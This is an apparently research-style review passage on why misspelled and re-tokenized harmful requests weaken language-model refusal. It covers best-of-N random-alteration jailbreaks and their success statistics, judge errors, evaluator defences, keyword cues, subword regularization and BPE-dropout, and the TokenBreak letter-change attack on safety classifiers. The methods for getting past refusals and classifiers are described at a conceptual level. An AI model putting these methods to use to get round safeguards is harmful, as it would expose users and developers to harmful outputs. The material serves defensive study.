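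The models also differed more from one another when characters were changed than when words were deleted. Tao and colleagues divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. This ratio rose from 2.0% with deleted words to 4.8% with changed characters for language models, and from 2.2% to 14.2% for embedding models. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that depends on the model, rose from 0.7% to 4.6% for language models.

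Tao and colleagues attribute these differences to the tokenizers, since each one splits a misspelled word differently. Embedding models with the same tokenizer responded more alike, with a spread of 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. But the models in each group also have largely the same architecture, which could also explain the similarity.

Results from the language models give a reason to doubt the tokenization explanation. Seven of them belong to the Qwen2.5 family and use the same tokenizer, yet their divergence at 10% character noise ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, which covers most of the 0.24 to 0.36 range for all 18 models. Models that receive the same fragments can evidently respond quite differently.

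The most direct test of the tokenizer's role used CANINE, a model that reads single characters and so has no subwords to fragment. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three subword models on sentence similarity in the same way. With 10% character noise, CANINE lost 30% of its clean score and the subword models lost 47% on average, so about two thirds of the loss remained without fragmentation. This estimate is rough because CANINE also had different pretraining.

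The researchers conclude that token changes don't explain everything. A missing word shifts an embedding model's representation about three times as much as a typo that disturbs the tokens equally.

Further training on text with changed characters lowered the language models' average divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with deleted words lowered it by the same amount, although deleting a word doesn't break the remaining words into fragments. Language models can apparently become more robust to typos without being trained on the fragments that typos create. However, the two averages cover different numbers of models, and in embedding models, training on character noise helped only against character noise.

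Fine-tuning with noisy examples had mixed effects on task accuracy. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 55% to 74% under the heaviest noise tested, and accuracy on clean text stayed at 91%. Accuracy in classifying news topics rose from 61% to 66% under the same noise but fell from 76% to 72% on clean text.

None of these experiments measured refusal. They support the second link of the tokenization explanation, that typos fragment words, but not the fourth, that fragmentation is what weakens the signal for refusal.

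### Low odds and many attempts

Over repeated attempts, chance can make a model look much less safe than it is on a single attempt. To test a defence, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B gave answers judged harmful to 26,946 of the 795,000 versions, or 3.4%.

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

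1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. A study that counts a request as successful once any version gets a harmful answer can therefore report a very high rate for a model that nearly always refuses. Repeated attempts don't explain why misspelling raised Llama-3-8B's rate in Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, because that rate was an average over all responses.

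The formula also assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. Suppose a tenth of them succeeded 34% of the time and the rest never did. The average would still be 3.4%, but no number of attempts would get harmful answers to more than a tenth of the requests. Armstrong and colleagues don't report rates for individual requests, so their average fits either pattern.

The rates probably differ a lot. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that when it was hard to get one model to answer a request, it was usually hard with other models too, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

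Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, built a statistical model around such differences. The probability that one response to one altered version is harmful is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T)).

α reflects how firmly the language model refuses the request in general, η is an extra resistance that varies at random between altered versions, and T is the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. Averaging p over many versions of a request gives that request's success rate, q. Biroli calls −ln q the request's barrier and finds that barriers roughly follow a bell curve.

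For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean barrier was 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.76. A request with the mean barrier therefore succeeded 1.2% of the time. A request whose barrier was one standard deviation lower succeeded 7% of the time, and one whose barrier was one standard deviation higher succeeded 0.2% of the time.

Easy requests succeed within a few attempts and only the hard ones remain, so the curve of successes changes shape with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues had described the curve with a power law, which has a fixed exponent, but in Biroli's data the exponent kept changing. The new model was fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request. It predicted the share of requests still without a harmful answer after up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. An earlier model that implies a fixed exponent was off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9 on the two language models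 tested.

Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to each token's embedding as it entered the model. Every word kept its usual spelling and tokens, which makes these experiments useful for judging the tokenizer's role. Refusals still failed: in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the median rate of responses flagged as harmful was 0.1% with the weakest noise and 4.5% at a stronger level. Random changes to letters gave a rate of 1.2% in the same model, and the results fit the same statistical form.

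Disturbances other than fragmentation can therefore make refusal fail too. But noise in the embeddings makes every token slightly unfamiliar, which may affect a model much as an unusual split does. The result therefore doesn't show that typos work through something other than fragmentation.

Hughes and colleagues found that randomly altering a request also gets harmful answers when the request is an image or a recording, so subword tokenization can't be the general reason it works.

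### Luck with unaltered requests

Chat models normally choose their words partly at random, so a correctly spelled request can be refused once and answered the next time. To measure the effect of altering a request, researchers need to send the correctly spelled version as many times as the altered ones. Armstrong and colleagues report no such control, so their 3.4% can't be attributed entirely to the alterations.

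Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, shows how much a model's responses can vary when the request stays the same. Four models responded to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels.

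That doesn't mean the models gave harmful answers to a quarter of the requests, because many requests were borderline, particularly those for copyrighted text, and some changes came from the measurement. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, 5% to 12% of the requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and inconsistent labelling.

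Hughes and colleagues ran the control, with 500 attempts per request. Altered versions got harmful answers to 3.5 times as many requests as clean versions did in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 22 times as many in GPT-4o, so the alterations added a great deal to the effect of repeated attempts alone.

However, the alterations did not reliably prevent refusal. When the researchers resent successful altered requests at the same temperature, only 15% to 46% of the new responses were harmful, depending on the model. This suggests that an alteration usually weakens the signal for refusal without removing it. This is compatible with the tokenization explanation, but also with any other account in which noise makes the model less certain.

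The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Biroli checked 500 responses by hand and found that only 14% of those the study's main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, the main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success for about three quarters of such requests.

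Armstrong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to judge its own responses, so the true rate could be well below 3.4%. An evaluator checked 1,000 of the supposedly harmful responses and flagged only 760 as harmful. They note that the evaluator may have been too lenient, so the other 240 weren't necessarily harmless.

### The same model as a judge of the request

The defence that Armstrong and colleagues tested puts an evaluator in front of the chat model:

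1. The evaluator reads the request but doesn't answer it. It decides whether the request could be dangerous or could be an attempt to trick the model.
2. It repeats this 25 times when Llama-3-8B is the evaluator. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one.
3. If the total is positive, the defence blocks the request.

Nine "yes" votes out of 25 are enough to block a request. The researchers tested 1,000 altered requests to which Llama-3-8B had given answers judged harmful, with Llama-3-8B also serving as the evaluator. It blocked 998 of them, along with one of 250 ordinary harmless questions.

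The evaluator and the chat model were the same model with the same tokenizer, so both split the altered words into the same pieces. If the evaluator recognized the danger, those pieces still contained enough information to identify it. The chat model would then have failed in how it used that information when writing a response. Aswal and Jaiswal's repair of Llama-3-8B also suggests this, since it left the tokenizer and the early layers unchanged.

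But the evaluator may have reacted partly to how strange the text looked, since it had instructions to look for trickery. It missed two of 159 harmful requests in their normal spelling, a slightly higher rate than for the altered ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that alterations make a request more suspicious, but two misses are too few to show this. The researchers didn't test altered harmless questions, which would show whether the evaluator recognizes harm or simply flags bad spelling.

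The comparison also favours the evaluator because it had 25 votes on each request, while the chat model had written only one response. The researchers had selected the requests because that response went wrong. The resampling results from Hughes and colleagues suggest that the chat model would have refused many of these requests on a second try. Collecting 25 new responses to each request would show how much of the difference between judging and answering remains.

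### A word that no longer works as a cue

Refusal training may teach a model to refuse when a request contains certain words. A misspelling could then weaken refusal by removing the expected word, however many tokens the new spelling has. This keyword explanation is similar to the tokenization explanation, but it attributes the weaker refusal to the missing word rather than to the word being split into more tokens.

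Kim and Kim tested how easily a refusal becomes attached to a word. They fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", using the same 256 harmful requests every time. About 51 of the requests contained the version's chosen word, and the training responses to those began with a stock refusal. The other responses gave only reasons against the request. For each of the five words, Kim and Kim then asked every version 50 harmless questions containing it. The table shows the share of these questions that the models answered. The middle column is the average for the four versions trained on other words.

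| Word in the question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to another word | Stock refusals tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 66% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 89% | 72% |

For every word, the model answered least often when training had tied the stock refusal to that word. About 51 examples were enough. The effect is fairly clear for "shoot", "steal" and "drug". For "money", most of the drop appeared whichever word the refusals were tied to, and the remaining 6 points are three questions out of 50.

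Kim and Kim also looked at which words most influenced the start of a response to 79 harmless questions with alarming wording. The most influential words were risky-looking ones in 61% of cases after training with stock refusals, and in none after training with reasons only.

The wording of the training responses also mattered. With 15 different phrasings of the refusal, the model answered 55% of such questions, up from 39%. It answered 71% when trained with reasons only, but just 44% when every response opened with "Thank you for asking!" before giving the reasons. A predictable opening seems to encourage a model to rely on surface cues, even when that opening isn't a refusal. Developers could reduce this reliance by changing the responses in the safety data and leave the tokenizer as it is.

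These experiments concern harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses. If refusals of harmful requests also depend on particular words, replacing those words should make refusal less likely, even without any misspelling. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this on harmful requests that Qwen3.5 models normally refuse. Replacing words associated with refusal lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 8 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On a second set of requests, the drop ranged from 16 to 24 points and did not shrink in larger models.

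Words therefore matter as cues, but most refusals remained when one was missing. The responses also became hardly more harmful, with the share judged harmful changing by between −1 and +3 points on the first set of requests. A model that misses a cue may stop refusing but still give a harmless answer, as Li and colleagues also found with altered spelling.

Other evidence for the keyword explanation is mixed. Li and colleagues' tests of altered safety words support it, but Banerjee and colleagues' translation experiment doesn't fit an account based on one key word. Larsen found that models labelled as refusing or complying did so more consistently when a request contained an obvious harmful word, but the correlation was only 0.18. Geh and colleagues weakened refusal by re-splitting correctly spelled text, which the loss of a word can't easily explain.

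Typos that form another common word could help separate the two explanations. Swapping letters in "blow" can give "bowl", which is probably a single token, or "bolw", which probably isn't. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. If it answers when "blow" is changed to "bowl", losing the original word was enough. If it answers only when "blow" is changed to "bolw", fragmentation probably matters. Researchers would need to test many such pairs, because "bowl" also has its own meaning.

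### Frontier models in late 2026

Published results on recent frontier models don't show how well they refuse requests with random typos. The nearest evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed changes to the text, such as encodings and role-play templates, got harmful answers in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models labeled it harmful.

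These rates are very low, but the changes did not include random misspelling, and Franco didn't run this part of the test on the newer Fable 5.1. A fixed change also produces the same text every time, so the test can't show the effect of trying many random versions. Requests reworded to be more persuasive worked much better on Fable 5.1, at 7.6%. Framing may matter more than spelling for these models.

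A test with typos would also have to separate refusal training from other safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5. A separate classifier stopped 794 of them before they reached the model, including 517 labelled harmless in outside datasets, and the model refused another 790. A misspelled request might get past the classifier but be refused by the model, or the classifier might stop a request that the model would have answered. A single refusal rate for the whole system would not distinguish between these cases.

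## Random token splitting during training

Refusal training normally shows a model each harmful request in only one token split. If misspellings weaken refusal by changing that split, training on many different splits should reduce the effect. Researchers in machine translation developed this technique, called subword regularization, and found that it helped their systems handle typos. Researchers later tried it on language models, but they tested question answering rather than refusal.

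### Subword regularization in translation

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, started from the fact that a translation system treats different splits of a sentence as completely different inputs. "Hello world" can enter the system as Hell + o + world or as He + llo + world, and a system that has seen only one of these may not understand the other. Kudo's method therefore draws a new split every time a sentence comes up in training. In the notation used earlier for SFT, training minimizes the average loss over splits,

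−E [log π(y | x)], with x drawn from P(x | X),

where X is the text, x is one of its splits and y is the desired output. Kudo also varied the splits of the output.

To draw plausible splits, the method gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability. It multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in a split to get P(x), and keeps the l most probable splits. It then chooses split xᵢ with probability

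P(xᵢ)^α / Σⱼ P(xⱼ)^α,

where the sum runs over the l splits and α controls how evenly the method chooses. Suppose a word has three splits with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With α = 1, the method draws them at those rates. With α = 0.1, it draws them 36%, 34% and 30% of the time.

Kudo measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation. Scores rose by about 1 to 2 points for most language pairs. The gains were larger with less training data. English to Vietnamese, with 133,000 sentence pairs, went from 25.6 to 27.7, while English to Czech, with 15 million, hardly changed. Some of the largest gains came on text unlike the training data, such as patents, where an English-German system improved from 15.6 to 25.8.

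Kudo's method needs its own kind of tokenizer, because ordinary BPE returns only one split. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a simpler way that works with BPE:

1. Split the word into characters.
2. List every merge that could apply to the current pieces, and drop each one from the list with probability p.
3. Of the merges that remain, apply the one that the tokenizer learned earliest.
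4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh list each time, and stop when no merge remains on the list.

The table shows two random draws for "lower", using the four merges of the toy tokenizer from earlier.

| Round | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l, o, w, e, r, · | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| 1 | Drops l + o, makes r· | Drops nothing, makes r· |
| 2 | Drops l + o, makes er· | Drops nothing, makes lo |
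| 3 | Drops l + o and stops | Drops e + r·, makes low |
| 4 | | Drops e + r· and stops |
| Result | l + o + w + er· | low + e + r· |

With p = 0, the method is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1, every character stays separate. Provilkov and colleagues mostly used p = 0.1, at which "lower" would keep its usual split about 87% of the time. They used random splits only in training and the usual splits afterwards.

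### Better translations of misspelled text

Provilkov and colleagues also tested their systems on text misspelled by removing, adding or replacing a single letter in about one word in ten. In English-to-German translation, BPE-dropout raised BLEU from 27.41 to 28.01 on clean text and from 24.45 to 26.03 on misspelled text. The loss from misspelling fell by a third, from 2.96 to 1.98 points. In three other comparisons, it fell by 28% to 44%.

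The systems were not trained on these misspellings, so varying the splits of correctly spelled words was enough to make them more robust to typos. This supports the idea that some of the damage from a typo comes from unfamiliar token sequences. But more than half of the loss remained in every case. The reduction also does not directly measure the tokenizer's share of the loss, because training on smaller pieces may teach a system more about spelling too.

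BPE-dropout helps partly because it makes common letter sequences appear more often as separate tokens. Ordinary BPE rarely produces these short tokens because it absorbs them into longer ones. Provilkov and colleagues found that a system trained with BPE-dropout learned more about which tokens share letters. When they compared tokens with similar embeddings, 29% of the four-letter sequences in a token's closest neighbours also occurred in the token itself, compared with 18% for ordinary BPE.

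Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with up to 29 million sentence pairs. They measured robustness as

R = BLEU on altered text / BLEU on clean text,

so that a system with better translations overall would not automatically look more robust. From English to German, R under artificial misspelling was 74% with ordinary BPE and 84% with BPE-dropout. BPE-dropout improved it in all eight translation directions, by 4 to 13 percentage points. It also helped when they changed the capitalization. Kudo's method usually helped too, but less.

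On clean text, neither method was clearly better than ordinary BPE, probably because the training sets were so large. More importantly for misspelled requests, neither method helped consistently on text written by internet users, which contained natural typos, grammar errors and emojis. BPE-dropout and ordinary BPE both scored 45.84 on one such test set when translating from French to English, and BPE-dropout scored slightly lower from English to French.

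Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained the common natural misspellings. If so, random splitting mostly helps with misspellings that are missing from the training data. Random splitting could still help refusal training, because a typo may appear many times in pretraining data but never in a request that the model should refuse.

### From translation to language models

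Random splitting also helps language models in some tests. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that moderate BPE-dropout eased some of their problems with tokenization, but higher drop rates made performance worse.

BPE-dropout is awkward to add to a finished model, however, because it can produce pieces that are no longer in the tokenizer's vocabulary, as Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *StochasTok*. Their method, StochasTok, avoids this. It tokenizes the text as usual, then picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, such as exam + ple for "example". It repeats this a number of times proportional to the length of the text.

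Sims and colleagues gave two small models six different splits of "The chef sighed and put the". The model trained with StochasTok continued with "dish on the table" for five of them. The model trained on the usual tokens gave a different continuation each time, such as "knife in his mouth". In the StochasTok model, each successive layer brought the activations for different splits of a word closer together, which did not happen in the other model. Sims and colleagues left robustness to spelling mistakes for future work.

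### Which splits a model sees in training

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues began with two flaws in how StochasTok chooses splits.

The first is bias. Suppose StochasTok has split a token into two pieces, one of which can be split further in only one way and the other in ten. It picks each piece half the time, so the first piece's only split comes up 50% of the time and each of the second piece's ten splits comes up 5% of the time.

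StochasTok also can't reach some splits, because each step replaces one token with two. In one example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", so no intermediate step leads from "revolution" to "re" + "vol" + "ution".

Steger and colleagues proposed two replacements that choose more evenly:

- StochasTok-Uni first decides how many times to split each token, at the same rates as StochasTok. It then picks evenly among all the ways to split the token that many times.
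- Uniform-K picks evenly among all splits of the whole text that are a given distance from the usual one. It can also move the boundaries between tokens, while the other methods only cut tokens into smaller pieces.

### Question answering with random splits

Steger and colleagues mainly tested models on word puzzles, such as finding which of four words has the most n's. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on 10,000 of these questions. The table shows its accuracy on questions split into their usual tokens and on questions split at random, with every possible split equally likely. The three randomized methods added about one split for every ten tokens.

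| Splits in fine-tuning | Usual tokens | Random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Without random splits in fine-tuning, the model lost 29.8 points, and Uniform-K reduced the loss to 4.8. With about one split per token in fine-tuning, all three methods reduced the loss to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on the usual tokens did not fall.

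Training with random splits was much less effective against splits that the researchers had chosen to make the model fail. These lowered the conventionally trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, well below chance. The Uniform-K model's accuracy fell by about 25 points, to 69.6%, although random splits hardly affected it.

In harder versions of this test, the range of splits included in training mattered most. Choosing more evenly from the same range made no significant difference. In translation, by contrast, Kudo found that drawing evenly from all possible splits lowered quality. But Kudo wanted better translations of ordinary text, which benefit from realistic splits, while a defence against deliberately chosen splits has to include unrealistic ones too.

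Steger and colleagues also found that BPE-dropout improved robustness, but its strength was hard to control. With the Llama 3 tokenizer and p = 0.1, one example sentence received from zero to six extra splits, averaging 0.75. StochasTok and its replacements let a developer set the number of splits directly.

### Pretraining, worked examples and real misspellings

Random splits in pretraining made a model worse at predicting text in its usual tokens. Steger and colleagues pretrained a model with 50 million parameters and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. StochasTok lowered perplexity from 475 to 30 on re-split text but raised it from 30 to 53 on text in its usual tokens. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model trained to predict many splits has to spread its probability among them. Fine-tuning can avoid the problem by varying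 only the splits of the prompt and keeping the response in its usual tokens.

Their only results on misspelled text come from the same small model. On a benchmark of tokenization problems, random splitting in pretraining lowered overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on questions with keyboard slips but fell from 38% to 27% on questions with abbreviations. These groups seem to be small, since the exact percentages for keyboard slips match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, a difference of five questions. So the evidence that random splitting makes language models more robust to typos is weak.

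Putting re-split examples in the prompt also helped, without further training. In one test, each prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B ten solved word puzzles before a new one. When the new puzzle was randomly split, accuracy was 70.3% with normally tokenized examples and 81.8% with examples split by StochasTok. Gains on general knowledge and common-sense benchmarks were mostly no more than a few points. In a separate test with five examples and splits chosen to cause failure, accuracy rose from 18.8% to around 50%.

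Steger and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. For a simplified model with one layer, they derive a limit on how much the output can change when k tokens change,

change in output ≤ c √k,

where c depends on the model's weights. This formula applies however the model was trained, so random splitting can improve the guarantee only by lowering c. Their measurements do suggest that fine-tuning on random splits makes a model less sensitive. The activations for different splits of a word moved closer together. But the proof assumes that changed tokens replace others in the same positions. Splitting a token adds a position and shifts everything after it, so the limit doesn't directly cover the splits that the experiments used.

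None of these experiments measured refusal. Steger and colleagues mention attacks on safety training as a reason for their work, but they tested only question answering and next-token prediction. Kudo, Provilkov and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues measured only translation.

### Randomly re-splitting incoming prompts

Some researchers have used random splitting after training, applying BPE-dropout to incoming prompts as a defence. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* proposed this in 2023 to counter odd-looking strings added to harmful requests. It deliberately replaces a prompt's canonical tokens with unusual ones, which is the opposite of the defence that restores them.

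As described earlier, the defence worked against added strings on two of three models, but it made Vicuna-7B answer plain harmful requests somewhat more often. It also made the models less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of another model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%.

Later studies kept the method as a standard comparison. *SafeDecoding* (2024) gives the example of splitting "breaking" into "break" and "ing", and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) uses the same version of the method.

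The broadest test is in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), which covered 59 small models and 11 kinds of attack. Re-splitting lowered the average attack success rate to around 20% for most kinds of attack, one of the best results among the defences that work on the prompt. However, it did so partly by making models misread the prompt. In one case, a model misread a harmful phrase as a similar-looking harmless one and gave an irrelevant answer. Models can misread ordinary questions in the same way, and the study found that normal performance suffered. Attacks on some models still succeeded 20% to 60% of the time.

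A low attack success rate under this defence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become better at refusing. Re-splitting also leaves misspellings uncorrected. BPE-dropout can split the typo "lwoer" into still smaller pieces, which might disrupt the model's processing enough to prevent a harmful answer, but it can't restore the word "lower" or its usual tokens.

### Would random splitting help refusal training?

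*Baseline Defenses* also suggested, but did not test, using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that models learn to refuse re-split harmful prompts. Steger and colleagues recommend random splits for fine-tuning in general. In safety training, a developer would keep the refusal in the data unchanged and randomly re-split the harmful prompt each time it appears, so the model would learn to give the same refusal for many token sequences of the same prompt.

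Random token splitting during training would probably help with the weakening of refusal that Geh and colleagues found as a request's tokens got further from the usual ones. Fine-tuning on 10,000 questions was enough to make a 1-billion-parameter model answer re-split questions almost as well as ordinary ones. Refusing may be harder to learn than answering one narrow type of puzzle, but both require the model to give the same response to different splits of the same text.

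Random splitting does not produce misspellings, because it divides a word without changing its letters or their order. No split of "lower" can produce "lwoer", so a model's safety training could include every possible split of every word in the data without including a typo.

Random splitting can still help indirectly, because some splits resemble typos. For example, the first draw in the table above has the same pieces as the typo "lwoer" in another order. A model that learns to recognize "lower" from that draw may recognize it more easily in the typo. The translation results suggest this happens to some extent, since the loss from misspelling fell by 28% to 44%. But those systems learned from random splits throughout training, on millions of sentences, while safety fine-tuning comes at the end and uses far less text.

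Some evidence also suggests that this kind of training carries over mainly to similar inputs. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* tested three models trained to resist one type of jailbreak prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, with rates near zero for attacks that resembled the training prompts. Naturally reworded requests still succeeded about 20% of the time, and attacks spread over several messages worked almost as well as before. It is unclear whether typos are similar enough to random token splits for the training to carry over to them.

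An experiment with random splitting could also help decide between the tokenization and coverage explanations. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same correctly spelled safety data, one with the usual tokens and one with random splits, and then test both on re-split and misspelled requests. If unfamiliar tokens are the main problem, the second copy should refuse much more often than the first in both tests. If it improves only on re-split requests, the unfamiliar spelling probably matters more. Li and colleagues' training on fragmented prompts couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

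### Small safety datasets and the risk of over-refusal

The amount of safety data varies widely. Olmo 3's SFT data has nearly as many safety prompts as Kudo's smallest translation dataset has sentence pairs, but *First Token Matters* (2026) trains on only 1,000 examples, for 15 or 20 epochs depending on the model.

Random splitting could suit small safety datasets, since Kudo found the largest gains with the least data. With a new split on each of 20 passes, 1,000 prompts would give the model up to 20,000 different token sequences. But random splitting adds no new words. If a harmful word never occurs in the safety data, the model doesn't learn to refuse any of its splits. It would have to apply what it learned about other words, or rely on what it learned about spelling in pretraining. Random splitting during pretraining would cover far more words, but it would take more compute, and it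 worsened predictions on ordinary text in the one small model that Steger and colleagues tested.

A low dropout rate could also leave important words with their usual split most of the time. At p = 0.1, the toy word "lower" gets an unusual split in about one draw out of eight. If a word occurs in only a few safety prompts, training might include only a few unusual splits of it. A higher rate would fix this, but too much BPE-dropout lowers performance.

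Splitting tokens only in the safety prompts could cause over-refusal. If all of those prompts call for a refusal, a broken-up word becomes a misleading cue to refuse, much as a misspelling can when only harmful prompts contain it. The model might then refuse harmless questions with typos too. If the developer instead splits all prompts at the same rate, refusals are as rare among the split prompts as in the rest of the data, so the model can't use the splits to predict whether to refuse.

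Random splitting of all prompts would avoid this false cue, but it doesn't settle how many harmful prompts the data should contain. *Baseline Defenses* notes that training only on harmful prompts with refusals quickly makes a model refuse everything. When the researchers instead mixed harmful prompts into mostly harmless data, Alpaca-7B stayed useful but still answered 89% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that SFT on fragmented prompts reduced harmful answers only by making models refuse harmless prompts more often.

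The refusals should probably keep their usual tokens. Provilkov and colleagues found that with 16 million sentence pairs, random splits in both the source text and the translation lowered BLEU from 34.4 to 33.7, while random splits in the source text alone raised it to 34.8. In refusal training, the prompt corresponds to the source text and the refusal to the translation. Splitting only the prompt lets the model learn to refuse many token sequences without having to learn many ways to split "I cannot" into tokens.

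## Byte-level models and classifiers with other tokenizers

Random splitting changes how a text is divided into tokens but keeps the same tokenizer. Developers can also switch to a tokenizer that handles misspelled words better, or to a model that reads bytes. Either change might be a remedy, and would also test whether fragmentation is what weakens refusal. So far, the evidence comes mainly from text classifiers and benchmark questions.

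### Classifiers with three kinds of tokenizer

In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested nine classifiers that detect spam, toxic comments or prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. For each task, they tested one classifier with each of three tokenizers, BPE, WordPiece and Unigram. A program made small letter changes to texts that a classifier had correctly flagged and checked whether the classifier now missed them.

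On average, the changes caused the classifiers with WordPiece tokenizers to misclassify 56% of the texts and those with BPE tokenizers to misclassify 11%. The classifiers with Unigram tokenizers misclassified none.

All three methods split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, but they choose the pieces differently. BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them. WordPiece takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. Unigram, the method behind Kudo's subword regularization, compares complete splits and chooses the one with the highest product of piece probabilities.

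A missing space shows how WordPiece and Unigram differ. Suppose someone types "themoon", and the vocabulary contains "the", "them", "moon", "o" and "on". WordPiece starts with the longest match, "them", and ends up with them + o + on. Unigram compares the probability of that split with the probability of the + moon. If the probabilities are 5% for "the", 0.1% for "moon", 0.5% for "them", 0.5% for "o" and 1% for "on", then the + moon is 200 times as probable, so Unigram keeps "moon" whole.

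Unigram can do this only when the letters of the word are still together and in order. If someone types "mooon", no tokenizer can find the piece "moon" in it. Unigram classifiers also aren't immune to letter changes, and Schulz and colleagues mention an earlier attack designed for them.

The classifiers also differed in more than their tokenizers. The BPE classifiers were all from the RoBERTa family, the WordPiece ones from BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones from DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. These families were pretrained differently, and each classifier was fine-tuned separately. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection detected only 36% of the unaltered texts, compared with 62% and 59% for the other two, so the program had fewer texts to alter, and these were perhaps more obvious injections.

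A second experiment avoids most of these problems because it keeps the classifier and changes only how it receives the text:

1. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text.
2. The program looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary.
3. If a piece is missing, the classifier's own tokenizer splits it further.

With this step, the letter changes fooled the WordPiece classifiers on 18% of the texts instead of 56%, and the BPE classifiers on 8% instead of 11%. A different split therefore prevented about two thirds of the WordPiece classifiers' failures but only about a quarter of the BPE classifiers'.

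This is good evidence that tokenization can cause a classifier to miss misspelled text. But the program had selected letter changes that worked, and that selection probably favoured changes that break up important words. The effect of ordinary typos may depend less on the tokenizer. The benefit was also smaller for BPE, which most chat models use.

A chat model may also react differently from a classifier. In one demonstration, Schulz and colleagues asked the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B to reveal a password. The model declined both the original request and an altered version that had got past a classifier.

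### What a typo changes in bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, each unaccented English letter takes one byte. ByT5, a model from Google, reads these bytes one at a time, so its vocabulary has only 259 entries: the 256 possible bytes and three special symbols.

The table compares the bytes of "lower" and three altered versions with their tokens in the toy vocabulary from earlier.

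| Text | Bytes | Toy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| lower | 108 111 119 101 114 | low + er· |
| lwoer | 108 119 111 101 114 | l + w + o + er· |
| llower | 108 108 111 119 101 114 | l + low + er· |
| Lower | 76 111 119 101 114 | L + o + w + er· |

Swapping two letters swaps two bytes and leaves the other three unchanged, but it removes the token "low" from the toy tokenizer's output. Capitalizing a letter changes one byte and also removes "low", because the toy tokenizer has no merge for the capital.

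A byte-level model like ByT5 doesn't use subwords, so a misspelling can't break them up. But the model must still map "lwoer" to the meaning of "lower", and an unfamiliar byte sequence could weaken refusal just as an unfamiliar token sequence could.

### Patches and their boundaries

Reading every byte separately takes a lot of compute, because a text has on average at least four times as many bytes as subword tokens (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, *Bolmo*, 2025). Many newer byte-level models therefore group bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network only once per patch.

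The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a model from Meta that Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) describe in *Byte Latent Transformer*, has three parts. A small encoder combines the bytes into patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder predicts the next bytes. A separate small model decides where each patch begins. It predicts every byte from the ones before it, and measures its uncertainty with the entropy

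H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

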